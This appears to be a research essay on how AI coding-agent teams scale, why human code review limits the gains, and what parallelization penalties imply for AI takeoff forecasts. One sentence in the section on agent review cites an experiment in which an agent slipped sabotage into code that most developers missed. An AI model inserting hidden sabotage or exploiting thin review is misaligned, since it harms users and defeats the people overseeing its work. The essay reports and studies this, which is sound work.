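Unlike the browser and the compiler, the new Bun now has real users who depend on it. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Bun, but an outside company, Prisma, also launched a service on the new version after it passed tests that the old version had failed.

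Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 36 man-months. For that much work, Boehm's formula for human projects gives a schedule of about 8 months, with a practical minimum of about 6. The agents took 11 days. Even if Sumner's estimate is several times too high, Boehm's minimum schedule for people clearly did not apply to the agents.

The Pragmatic Engineer lists what made this possible: an engineer who knew the codebase very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. The old program could be added to this list, because it already contained every design decision and every connection between modules. The agents therefore didn't have to do the kind of work Brooks considered hardest, and could translate files separately without negotiating how they should fit together.

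### How much faster the teams were

None of these accounts gives the time one agent would have taken, but three give the number of tokens the agents wrote, which allows a rough estimate. The table compares the time each team took with the time one agent would need just to write the same amount of text, assuming a plausible speed for models of this kind of 50 to 100 tokens a second. The browser figures come from a display that Willison reproduced, which shows the group of agents working on page styling.

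| Project | Agents at once | Tokens written | Time taken | Time for one agent to write as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 140 million | 14 days | 16–32 days |
| Bun | 64 | 690 million | 11 days | 80–160 days |
| Browser, page styling | about 120 | 514 million | 1.9 days | 60–119 days |

By this measure, the compiler team wrote one to two times as fast as a lone agent could, the Bun team 7 to 15 times and the browser group 31 to 62 times. The teams' advantage in getting through this much work was larger than these figures, because a lone agent would also have had to read, compile and run tests, much of which the teams did in parallel. This applies especially to the compiler team, whose agents must have spent most of their time on something other than writing.

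But a lone agent might have needed less text, because it would have had no conflicts to resolve and less duplicate code to write, and it could have skipped some of the reviewing. This effect can be large. One of the two SQLite swarms wrote more than six times as much code as the other for the same result. Lin's claim that his system gives "linear scaling of token throughput" has the same weakness, because twice as many agents could write twice as much text without finishing the program twice as soon.

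The Bun figure is the most informative because the team had to produce a fixed result and did. A roughly tenfold speedup from 64 agents would be a large gain, but with diminishing returns. It would also exceed the speedup in any controlled test, though those tests used smaller teams and shorter jobs.

In these projects, slowdowns were mainly problems that the builders ran into and then fixed. Twenty agents queued for one lock, 16 worked on the same kernel bug, and a swarm accumulated conflicts until Lin stopped it. Each time, a person changed the organisation or the tests, and the team made progress again. This supports Brooks, who thought good organisation made large teams possible, more than it supports Casado and Nagaraj. Copies do have one advantage here, because a manager can stop hundreds of them, rewrite their instructions and restart them all within an hour, which would take a human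 organisation months.

All four jobs also had something to check the work against. The browser had public standards, the compiler had test suites and GCC, SQLite had its manual, and Bun had a working original. Models may also have learned from the source code of existing browsers, compilers and databases, which would make these jobs easier than new software of the same size. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, thinks Fable is at its best on hard, focused tasks "with clear reward functions". Yan had the same reservation about the browser and the compiler. A company that is still working out what its customers want has no such standard, so its agents would have to wait for people to make decisions that had already been made for these four projects.

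The builders work for companies that sell agents, and they chose which projects to write about. Their accounts are franker than most advertising, since Lin describes five failed designs and Carlini lists what his compiler cannot do. But a project that failed completely would probably not have become a blog post, so the published cases are better evidence of what large teams of agents can sometimes do than of what usually happens when a company adds them to a project.

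The projects also fit Gustafson's point that people with more processors take on bigger problems. Sumner doubts that his team would ever have spent a year on the translation, and thinks that without agents it would have kept fixing the old bugs. If he is right, the agents made it worthwhile to start a project, whereas Brooks wrote about trying to speed up one that was already late.

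## Review, testing and release as the next limit

Agents wrote most of Bun's Rust code in nine hours, then needed days more to make it compile and pass its tests. Other projects may hit the same imbalance, because somebody also has to decide what to build, review each change, test it and release the result. Brooks's rule of thumb gives coding a sixth of the schedule, and much of the remaining work has to wait for people, so adding copies that write code makes the queue longer.

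### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer and did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

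| | Before the announcement | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times, but that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, relative to developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their cautious estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the usage levels of April 2026. Even this comparison is not a clean experiment, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither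 figure is statistically firm, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The effect on review is clearer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. By rough arithmetic, the number of pull requests with a written human review rose by two-thirds and the number without one quadrupled. The company reached its target mainly by letting changes bypass its human reviewers. Pull requests that did get a written review also took longer to merge. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of them took more than 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

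This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss defects that surface months later and code that is hard to maintain. The company was close to an ideal site for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

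Thin review is common elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, although maintainers may have reviewed some without recording it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. AI-written pull requests received human review somewhat less often than others, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate was much lower for contributors it calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents. It fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed set of active repositories.

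### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding reaches the finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table adds up the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended.

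| Stage | Output compared with a developer without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The increase in lines of code means little, because agents write wordy code. Wordiness is a weaker explanation for why commits rose 180% but releases only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the human work that each later stage needs. They fitted a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and found that extra output from one stage is a poor substitute for effort at the next. If human effort stays fixed, their fitted formula implies that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

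Demirer and colleagues fitted this model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, more than the formula allows, probably because they also help with later steps such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck therefore seems to move as the tools improve. The model is very simple, and Demirer and colleagues warn against treating it as a description of how software is really made.

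The data cover only public repositories and follow developers for about 30 weeks after they adopt a tool, which may be too short for long projects to reach a release. Everyone in the sample had adopted their tool by the end of 2025. Most developers publish no releases, so the release estimate is based on a minority of the sample. The number of releases also doesn't show whether teams put more into each one.

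App stores show a similar pattern. Before the spring of 2025, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. But each month's new apps collected roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months in 2025 as in 2024. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not have found them. Neither explanation is much evidence about how fast a team could finish one program that people already want.

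### Decisions that need a person

Jacky Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats human judgement as the serial fraction. It models a job as a long series of decisions. An agent can guess what the person wants for most of them, and the person has to make the rest, which are "novel".

Suppose a job has 1,000 decisions that take a minute each, and 10% are novel. One person needs 100 minutes for the novel decisions, and agents can divide the other 900. A hundred agents would finish the job 9.2 times as fast as one worker, and adding more agents could never make it more than 10 times as fast.

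The model also counts human time spent checking the agents' work and correcting mistakes. In Liang's simulation of a job with 10% novel decisions, these tasks bring human effort to 38% of the total, which would limit one person to a speedup of about 2.7. Most of that effort goes into correcting errors, so a more accurate agent that fixes most of its own mistakes needs slightly less human effort than this, even on a job with three times as many novel decisions. But in the model, human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the job, however good the agent is.

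That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that a fixed share of decisions needs a person, and the simulation's numbers were chosen rather than measured. Liang points out that one high-level decision can settle many smaller ones, and that an agent that learned during the job would need to ask less and less. Several people can also make different decisions at the same time, so novel decisions are not strictly serial. The model is more useful for showing what would have to change than for predicting a limit. Agents would have to get better at inferring what people want, and McKinney expects deciding what to build to stay hard even with a flawless coding agent.

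### Supervising several agents

Until then, somebody has to answer the agents' questions. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. One delegated small, isolated issues to 20 agents in the cloud.

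Most of the developers had started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for an agent, a build or a test. They then had to work out which tasks depended on each other and keep the agents out of each other's files. They missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, forgot which session was working on which feature, and struggled to resume work after an interruption. One developer who ran five or six agents at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". In Gunther's model of one repairman serving many machines, this developer is a fully occupied repairman, and any further agents would mostly wait.

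Better tools can somewhat raise the number of agents one person can supervise. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans tasks around their dependencies, logs each agent's work and shows which agent needs attention. They tested it with 16 developers on short tasks. On average, the developers completed tickets 63% faster with the tool and supervised one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool made it easier to see what the agents were doing, but judging whether the work was right took as much attention as before.

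### Giving the review to agents

Agents could also do the reviewing, since human review is slow and can miss serious problems. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, a coding agent writes 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads ordinary prose at about five. A person would therefore take six to nine times as long to read an agent's output as the agent took to write it. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers missed sabotage that an agent had put into their code.

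Agents already review each other's work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The median wait for the first AI review was under five minutes. In about 84% of these cases, the same product both wrote and reviewed the code, which matters because copies of a model tend to miss the same mistakes. The study did not check whether the reviews were correct.

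Yang, He and colleagues provide better evidence on that in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Then they asked agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught the bug in 71.9% of 1,000 such tasks from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%.

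Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure is impressive because any review those changes received had missed the bugs. It doesn't show that agents review better than people, since the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. The figure also doesn't count false alarms, and too many of those would delay whoever wrote the code.

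Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on parts of the project outside the change. Agents also missed more bugs in large, mixed changes and more bugs that required reasoning across several files. Semantic conflicts between parallel agents' changes often require this kind of reasoning, so automated review is weakest on the bugs that a large team most needs it to catch. The agents rarely ran the code (Opus 5 did so in fewer than 10% of its turns), so running it more often is an obvious way to improve.

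Adding agents was again an expensive way to get better results. Prompting a single agent to explore more raised detection by 5.8% and cost by 10%, while a team of reviewers raised detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Even so, different agents can review different changes at once, so review in a large project no longer has to wait for a few people. A team that accepts a miss rate of a quarter or more on known bugs could already remove most of the review queue, and the trend over five months suggests the price will fall.

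### Limits that remain without people

If people left the process, their reading speed, working hours and limited attention would no longer slow it. Tests would still take time to run, and the team would still have to combine its changes into one main version.

If a project's tests take 30 minutes and its merge queue tests one change at a time on top of the ones before it, the queue can pass 48 changes a day, however many agents are writing. Teams get around this by testing in batches. If each change has an independent 5% chance of breaking something, a batch of ten passes 60% of the time, but a batch of fifty passes only 8% of the time. After a failure, the team has to split the batch and test again to find the faulty change. A queue can also start testing the second change before the first has finished, on the assumption that the first will pass, and discard that work if it fails. Both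 methods use more computers to save time, and both work better when agents make fewer mistakes, so good review before the queue makes the queue faster. Cursor removed its integrator and let small errors into the main version, which avoids the queue but leaves the repairs for a final step.

More computers can also shorten testing, since different tests can run on different machines. Testing then takes at least as long as the longest single test, unless agents can split it. Good modules help again, because a change to one module may need only that module's tests. Some checks take a fixed time on any hardware, such as watching whether a program's memory use creeps up over a day. Release can also be slow, because companies often give a new version to a small share of users first and wait to see what breaks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* leaves out of its model delays that faster thinking would not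 shorten, giving user interviews and regulatory approval as examples.

These limits are real but much looser than the human ones. Suppose 50 changes each build on the one before, and nobody starts a change until the last one has passed its tests. With half-hour tests, the 50 changes take at least 25 hours, even if writing the code takes no time. If each change also waits a day for a human reviewer, they take ten working weeks.

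## What this implies for the speed of AI takeoff

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

Brooks's law matters for takeoff speed because writing and testing code is a large part of AI research. Once AI can do all of that research, a company can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, and they will improve the software they run on. How much faster AI then improves depends partly on how much each extra copy adds to the research.

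### How copies could speed up their own development

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a company that has just trained a leading model could therefore use the same chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second, and many millions within a few years. The first systems that can do all AI research may need much more computing power for each task. If a copy had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the computing power needed for each task to fall soon afterwards as software improves.

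The copies would look for better training methods, data and tools. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out that a company can use the resulting gains to run more copies, faster copies or smarter ones. These copies then look for further improvements, so each improvement can help produce the next even if the company buys no more chips.

But improvements also get harder to find. Forethought illustrates the two effects with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Progress then keeps accelerating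 and, in theory, becomes infinite after eight months. Forethought calls the second case a software intelligence explosion and expects physical limits to end one eventually.

The example assumes that two researchers write twice as many papers as one, which Brooks would have disputed. Suppose instead that the output of N copies grows as N^0.55. Two copies then write about 1.46 papers a month, so the second doubling in the fast case takes 2.05 months rather than 1.5. Each later doubling takes slightly longer than the one before, so progress slows. In this example, progress accelerates only if the exponent is above about 0.585.

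### The parallelization penalty

Forecasters write that exponent as λ and call it the parallelization penalty. N researchers working in parallel count as N^λ units of effective research. If λ is 1, dividing the work loses nothing, and if λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing. The table shows how much more effective research a company gets from more copies of equal skill.

| Increase in copies | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.55 | λ = 0.7 |
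|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 3.5 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 6.3 times | 12.6 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 16 times | 45 times | 126 times |

A small difference in λ matters little if the number of copies grows tenfold, but a lot if it grows a thousandfold, as it might well at an automated AI company.

With any λ between 0 and 1, adding copies always speeds up the work and the speedup has no upper limit, as with the square-root speedup considered earlier. A forecaster who uses this formula has therefore already assumed that copies escape Brooks's law in the strict sense, leaving open only how steeply returns diminish.

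### Where the values of λ come from

Davidson's takeoff model uses 0.7. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6 and says in a footnote, "We're not aware of good evidence about the value of this parameter."

Other values of λ come from online discussions among forecasters. One participant gave a median of 0.4 and had heard of possible evidence for values as low as 0.2. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found 0.4 hard to believe across the whole range of team sizes, because it would make 1,000 average researchers at OpenAI worth only one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed. He thought it much more reasonable that 1,000 researchers might be worth 100 working 2.5 times as fast, although an exponent of 0.4 produces both figures. His own median was about 0.55 for the team sizes that matter. He also suspected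 that he and the other participant defined λ differently, because the other participant's figure might include the shortage of computing power for experiments.

In another discussion, Greenblatt himself used 0.4, describing it as about the harshest penalty he had heard of. He thought it came from studies of software engineering but did not say which ones. The low end of the range is therefore based partly on one forecaster's memory of research on human programmers.

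People and copies differ in ways that affect λ, so better data on people would not settle the matter. Davidson points out that when a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average quality of its researchers falls. Both effects look like a parallelization penalty in the data, and neither applies to copies, so he expects λ to be higher for AI. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower λ.

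The coding projects give another rough check on λ. If a team of N agents works S times as fast as one, then λ is log S divided by log N. In Lyu and colleagues' runs with Claude Opus 5.5, 5 to 14 agents were about twice as fast as one, which implies a λ between 0.26 and 0.43. In Lin's early browser team, twenty agents got as much done as two or three, which implies 0.23 to 0.37. In the translation of Bun, 64 agents wrote code 7 to 15 times as fast as one, which implies 0.47 to 0.65. These figures cover most of the range that forecasters argue about, but they come from building programs to a known specification, and research may be easier or harder to divide among agents.

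### More copies and faster copies

A company can use its chips to run more copies or to run each copy faster. A copy that runs 30 times as fast can finish a chain of dependent steps 30 times as fast, but 30 copies at normal speed can't, because each step has to wait for the one before. The penalty λ therefore applies to the number of copies but not to their speed.

Forethought's August 2025 report estimates how much extra copies and faster thinking would each speed up software progress. In its example, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. With λ at 0.6, 30 times as many researchers multiply effective labour by only 7.7, while thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which Forethought holds constant and weights equally with labour, so it takes the square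 root of both figures. The extra copies alone would then make software progress 2.8 times as fast, the faster thinking alone 5.5 times, and both together about 15 times.

Greenblatt and Lifland address the same question in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 people, none better than today's median, and one week to work. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 people, all as good as the best today, and 50 years to work.

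They argue that anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp should expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. By analogy, he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

The comparison allows for a penalty that grows with staff size. NormalCorp has five times SlowCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's, but Greenblatt and Lifland treat the two increases as equally valuable. This amounts to a λ of 0.7 at the smaller scale and 0.3 at the larger one. Each increase is then worth a factor of about three, and the rest of AutomatedCorp's gain comes from speed and skill.

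Someone who thinks Brooks's law applies to copies could object to two of the assumptions. The 50-fold speed includes a gain from copies coordinating and sharing information better than people do, so the premise already contains part of the disputed advantage. The comparison also assumes that someone has solved the problem of copies all thinking alike.

A different objection is that companies may already have a good balance between staff and chips, so that adding labour might help little even if cutting it would hurt a lot. Similarly, a farmer with 100 times less water grows much less wheat, but one with 100 times more doesn't grow much more. Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference, because the computing power behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since the early 2010s without researchers running into such a narrow range. His reply has some force, but it shows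 that the field has adapted to huge changes in chips, which is weaker evidence about a sudden jump in labour while chips stay fixed.

If running one copy 50 times as fast takes the same chips as running 50 copies at normal speed, as Greenblatt roughly assumes, a company should prefer speed. At a λ of 0.6, 50 times the speed is worth nearly five times as much as 50 times the copies. Davidson concluded from this that a harsh parallelization penalty could make the jump at full automation larger, because AI companies can speed up their researchers in a way that human companies cannot.

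Two things limit the gains from running fewer, faster copies. Models use chips more efficiently when they run slowly, so making each copy 30 times as fast on the same chips leaves less than one-thirtieth as many copies. Faster copies also still have to wait for their experiments. If a researcher spends 10% of the time waiting for training runs, thinking 30 times as fast makes the whole job only 7.7 times as fast.

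### What Forethought's two reports conclude

Both reports rely on r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort on it doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does the research, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

The March report estimates r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. The best data, on image recognition, give 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1 and that an explosion is plausible.

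The March report illustrates this with an initial software doubling time of one month, ignoring the parallelization penalty. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year.

The August report adds the penalty as a λ of 0.6, which it combines with the equal weight on experiments to get an overall exponent p of 0.3. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. At an r of 3, that is 87% as long instead of 63%, and at an r of 0.7, it is 9% longer instead of 35%. In this model, with r fixed, the penalty makes both acceleration and deceleration more gradual but does not change which one occurs.

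Forethought then ran many simulations with different values for its uncertain inputs. It estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the numbers. The model holds computing power constant, which probably understates progress. It also assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe, which would overstate progress if companies did pause.

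The simulations treat r and the parallelization penalty, λ, as unrelated, but in the underlying equations r depends on λ. With Forethought's median values for everything else, r equals twice λ, so progress accelerates at a λ of 0.6 (r = 1.2) and slows at a λ of 0.4 (r = 0.8). The threshold between the two, r = 1, is at a λ of 0.5.

Someone who prefers a λ of 0.4 can still accept the explosion. Forethought estimated r from the record of human researchers, so the estimate already includes the human penalty, and a forecaster who assumed a lower λ for people would have to change other values to fit the same record. Brooks's law matters to the forecast if copies coordinate better or worse than those researchers did, and the difference could then determine whether progress accelerates at all.

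Forethought does allow for better coordination when it estimates how far software could improve before reaching its limits. It guesses that copies sharing their internal states, as Patel imagines, might raise the abilities of large teams by 3 to 10 times.

### Trammell's case for a ceiling

Every calculation so far uses N^λ, which grows without limit as N increases. At a λ of 0.4, this implies that a company with about 2.5 million times as many researchers could finish a year of research in a day. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls this kind of extrapolation implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

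He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. A larger team would be useful if they had an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let them test many ideas at once, but until then the extra engineers mostly wait.

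Trammell calls whatever lets more people or machines work usefully at the same time "parallelization technology". In his model, the amount of research done depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. At any given moment, the available technology limits how many researchers can work usefully, but better technology raises that limit. One of his examples is Anthropic's development of agent teams, which let a single project use more computing power at once.

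It is hard to tell from small experiments whether speedup has a ceiling or λ is constant. Under Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 5%, ten agents work 6.9 times as fast as one, and a constant λ of 0.84 gives the same result. With 1,000 agents, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of about 20, while the constant λ gives about 330. If the ceiling were real, a forecaster who fitted λ to a team of ten and applied it to a thousand would overestimate the speedup by a factor of 17.

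Even AI research needs coordination, because no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment and keep the best result. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it within the age of the universe. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better if they know how earlier attempts turned out.

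He names two bottlenecks in AI research, both similar to ones Brooks described. The first is that experiments have serial depth. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs in parallel but don't necessarily shorten any of them. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

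What happens after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases.

- **The ceiling keeps up:** parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research. The usual models are then right, and progress can explode as they predict.
- **The ceiling lags:** parallelization technology improves faster than the technological frontier advances but more slowly than the supply of research. Progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
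- **The ceiling barely rises:** parallelization technology improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

With Forethought's median values, software progress accelerates only slightly, as each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the last. The model treats a doubling of software as equivalent to a doubling of the number of copies. Suppose the gain does arrive as extra copies, but the number able to work together less than doubles each time. If that number grows by a factor of 1.78, doublings take a constant time, and if it grows by less, progress slows. This threshold is specific to Forethought's numbers, and Trammell's model measures technology differently. The threshold would be lower if software gains made the copies smarter instead of more numerous.

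### A single jump from copying

Like Patel, Trammell thinks copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. Switching from human to machine researchers could therefore bring a large one-time increase in the limit on how many can work together. But if the number of AI researchers keeps growing quickly, it may eventually reach the new limit, and progress would then depend on how fast that limit rises.

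Forethought's August report illustrates why one jump might not be enough. It roughly estimates that an explosion could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers thinking 30 times as fast as people to 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. If 100,000 copies could work together usefully at the start (an invented figure, and more than anyone has shown), that ceiling would have to rise 300-fold during the explosion for all 30 million to have useful work.

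Recent coding projects suggest that teams can sometimes raise the ceiling quickly. Cursor's redesign of its swarm and Carlini's new way of testing the Linux kernel each took weeks or months. However, people devised both changes, each to solve a particular problem that had already appeared. Trammell argues that raising the ceiling is a research problem with the same constraints as any other. This weakens the case for a fast takeoff, though AI researchers could work on this problem too.

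Trammell thinks that automating research will still probably produce a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its timing, is incomplete. He does not conclude that takeoff will be slow. He also thinks that parallelization technology has historically improved fast enough that research was usually limited more by a shortage of researchers than by how many could usefully work in parallel, so a binding limit on parallel work would be fairly new.

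He also lists ways in which AI could speed up research without large numbers of copies. Each copy could get better at choosing which experiments to run. Copies would presumably not leave to start competing companies the way human researchers do. And although copies today think too much alike, developers might eventually train them to be more varied than any human team. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he also raised the possibility that, because neural networks can grow, a company could build one integrated mind three times as big instead of hiring three people. That mind would have no colleagues to coordinate with. A company that improved its models mainly in this way would avoid Brooks's law the way Casado and Nagaraj's small companies do, by not enlarging the team.

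### Research that still needs people

Trammell and Forethought both ask what happens after full automation, but there is another limit before that point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models a company in which AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. It proves that research capacity in this model has a finite limit, however much computing power the company adds.

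If m is the share of tasks that only people can do and L is the human workforce, the limit is

L / m^(1/(1−σ)).

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. As σ approaches 0, such substitution becomes impossible and the limit falls to L/m, which is the limit from Amdahl's law with the human tasks as the serial fraction. A company with 1,000 researchers in which people must do 10% of the tasks could then never do more research than 10,000 people. If σ is 0.5, the limit rises to 100,000 people.

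Adding copies cannot raise this limit, because m, L and σ do not depend on the number of copies. More capable copies can raise it by taking over some of the remaining tasks. Lowering m from 10% to 1% raises the limit tenfold when σ is near 0 and a hundredfold when it is 0.5. On this model, a company close to the limit would gain more from extending its AI to new tasks than from making it cheaper to run. The limit disappears once AI can do every task, and any ceiling after that has to come from the causes Trammell describes.

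### What companies' figures can show

AI companies already run more agents than any published experiment has. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents working at once but had not seen a sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Suppose a company with 3,000 researchers (an invented number) adds 30,000 agents, each as good as one of those researchers. Its research workforce has grown 11-fold. Even at a λ of 0.4, its effective labour should be 2.6 times as large, so if progress did not double, that would look like evidence of a harsher parallelization penalty.

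But the agents are probably not as good as its researchers, and many of them may be waiting for somebody to check their work. They also compete for chips with their own experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight, as in Forethought's model, and the chips for experiments stay the same, a λ of 0.4 implies progress only 1.6 times as fast, so a forecaster should not expect the speed of progress to double.

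If a company changes only the number of agents, it is hard even in principle to tell whether coordination or a shortage of chips is limiting progress. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that labour and experiments have equal weight. Doubling the agents then makes progress 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. Now suppose that the agents coordinate perfectly, so that λ is 1, but that labour has 30% of the weight and experiments 70%. Doubling the agents also makes progress 1.23 times as fast. Someone who saw only the number of agents and the rate of progress couldn't tell whether the company needed better coordination, as in the first case, or more chips, as in the second.

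Economists have tried to estimate separately how much chips matter, using what OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek spent on researchers and computing power over about a decade. Labour appeared able to replace chips easily when they measured total computing power, but hardly at all when they measured how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. The data were partly guesswork and covered four companies, so the estimates mainly show how much the result depends on how computing power is measured.

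### Experiments that would measure the scaling

Trammell thinks researchers could measure parallelizability directly but have barely begun to. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. His example is training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Programmers already compete to train it to a set standard in the shortest time, so progress would be easy to score.

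The fixed period matters because it helps separate two causes of slower research. Extra agents get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, and the easy improvements run out as the project goes on. If every group starts from the same program and has the same amount of time, differences between groups come mostly from the first cause, although a large group will also use up easy improvements sooner.

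Researchers could then repeat the experiment with better tools for planning and sharing results, to see how much the useful group size changes. This would be the first measurement of how fast parallelization technology improves, which determines which of Trammell's three cases applies. He also suggests studying improvements already made to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently of each other, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if each one helps only when combined with earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence.

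To separate the effect of coordination from that of chips, the experiment would also need to vary the computing power available for test runs. Doubling the agents gave the same result in the two cases above, but doubling the chips would make progress 1.41 times as fast with equal weights and 1.62 times as fast with a weight of 70% on experiments. Researchers at Epoch AI have proposed a similar experiment on people, giving randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much software progress they make.

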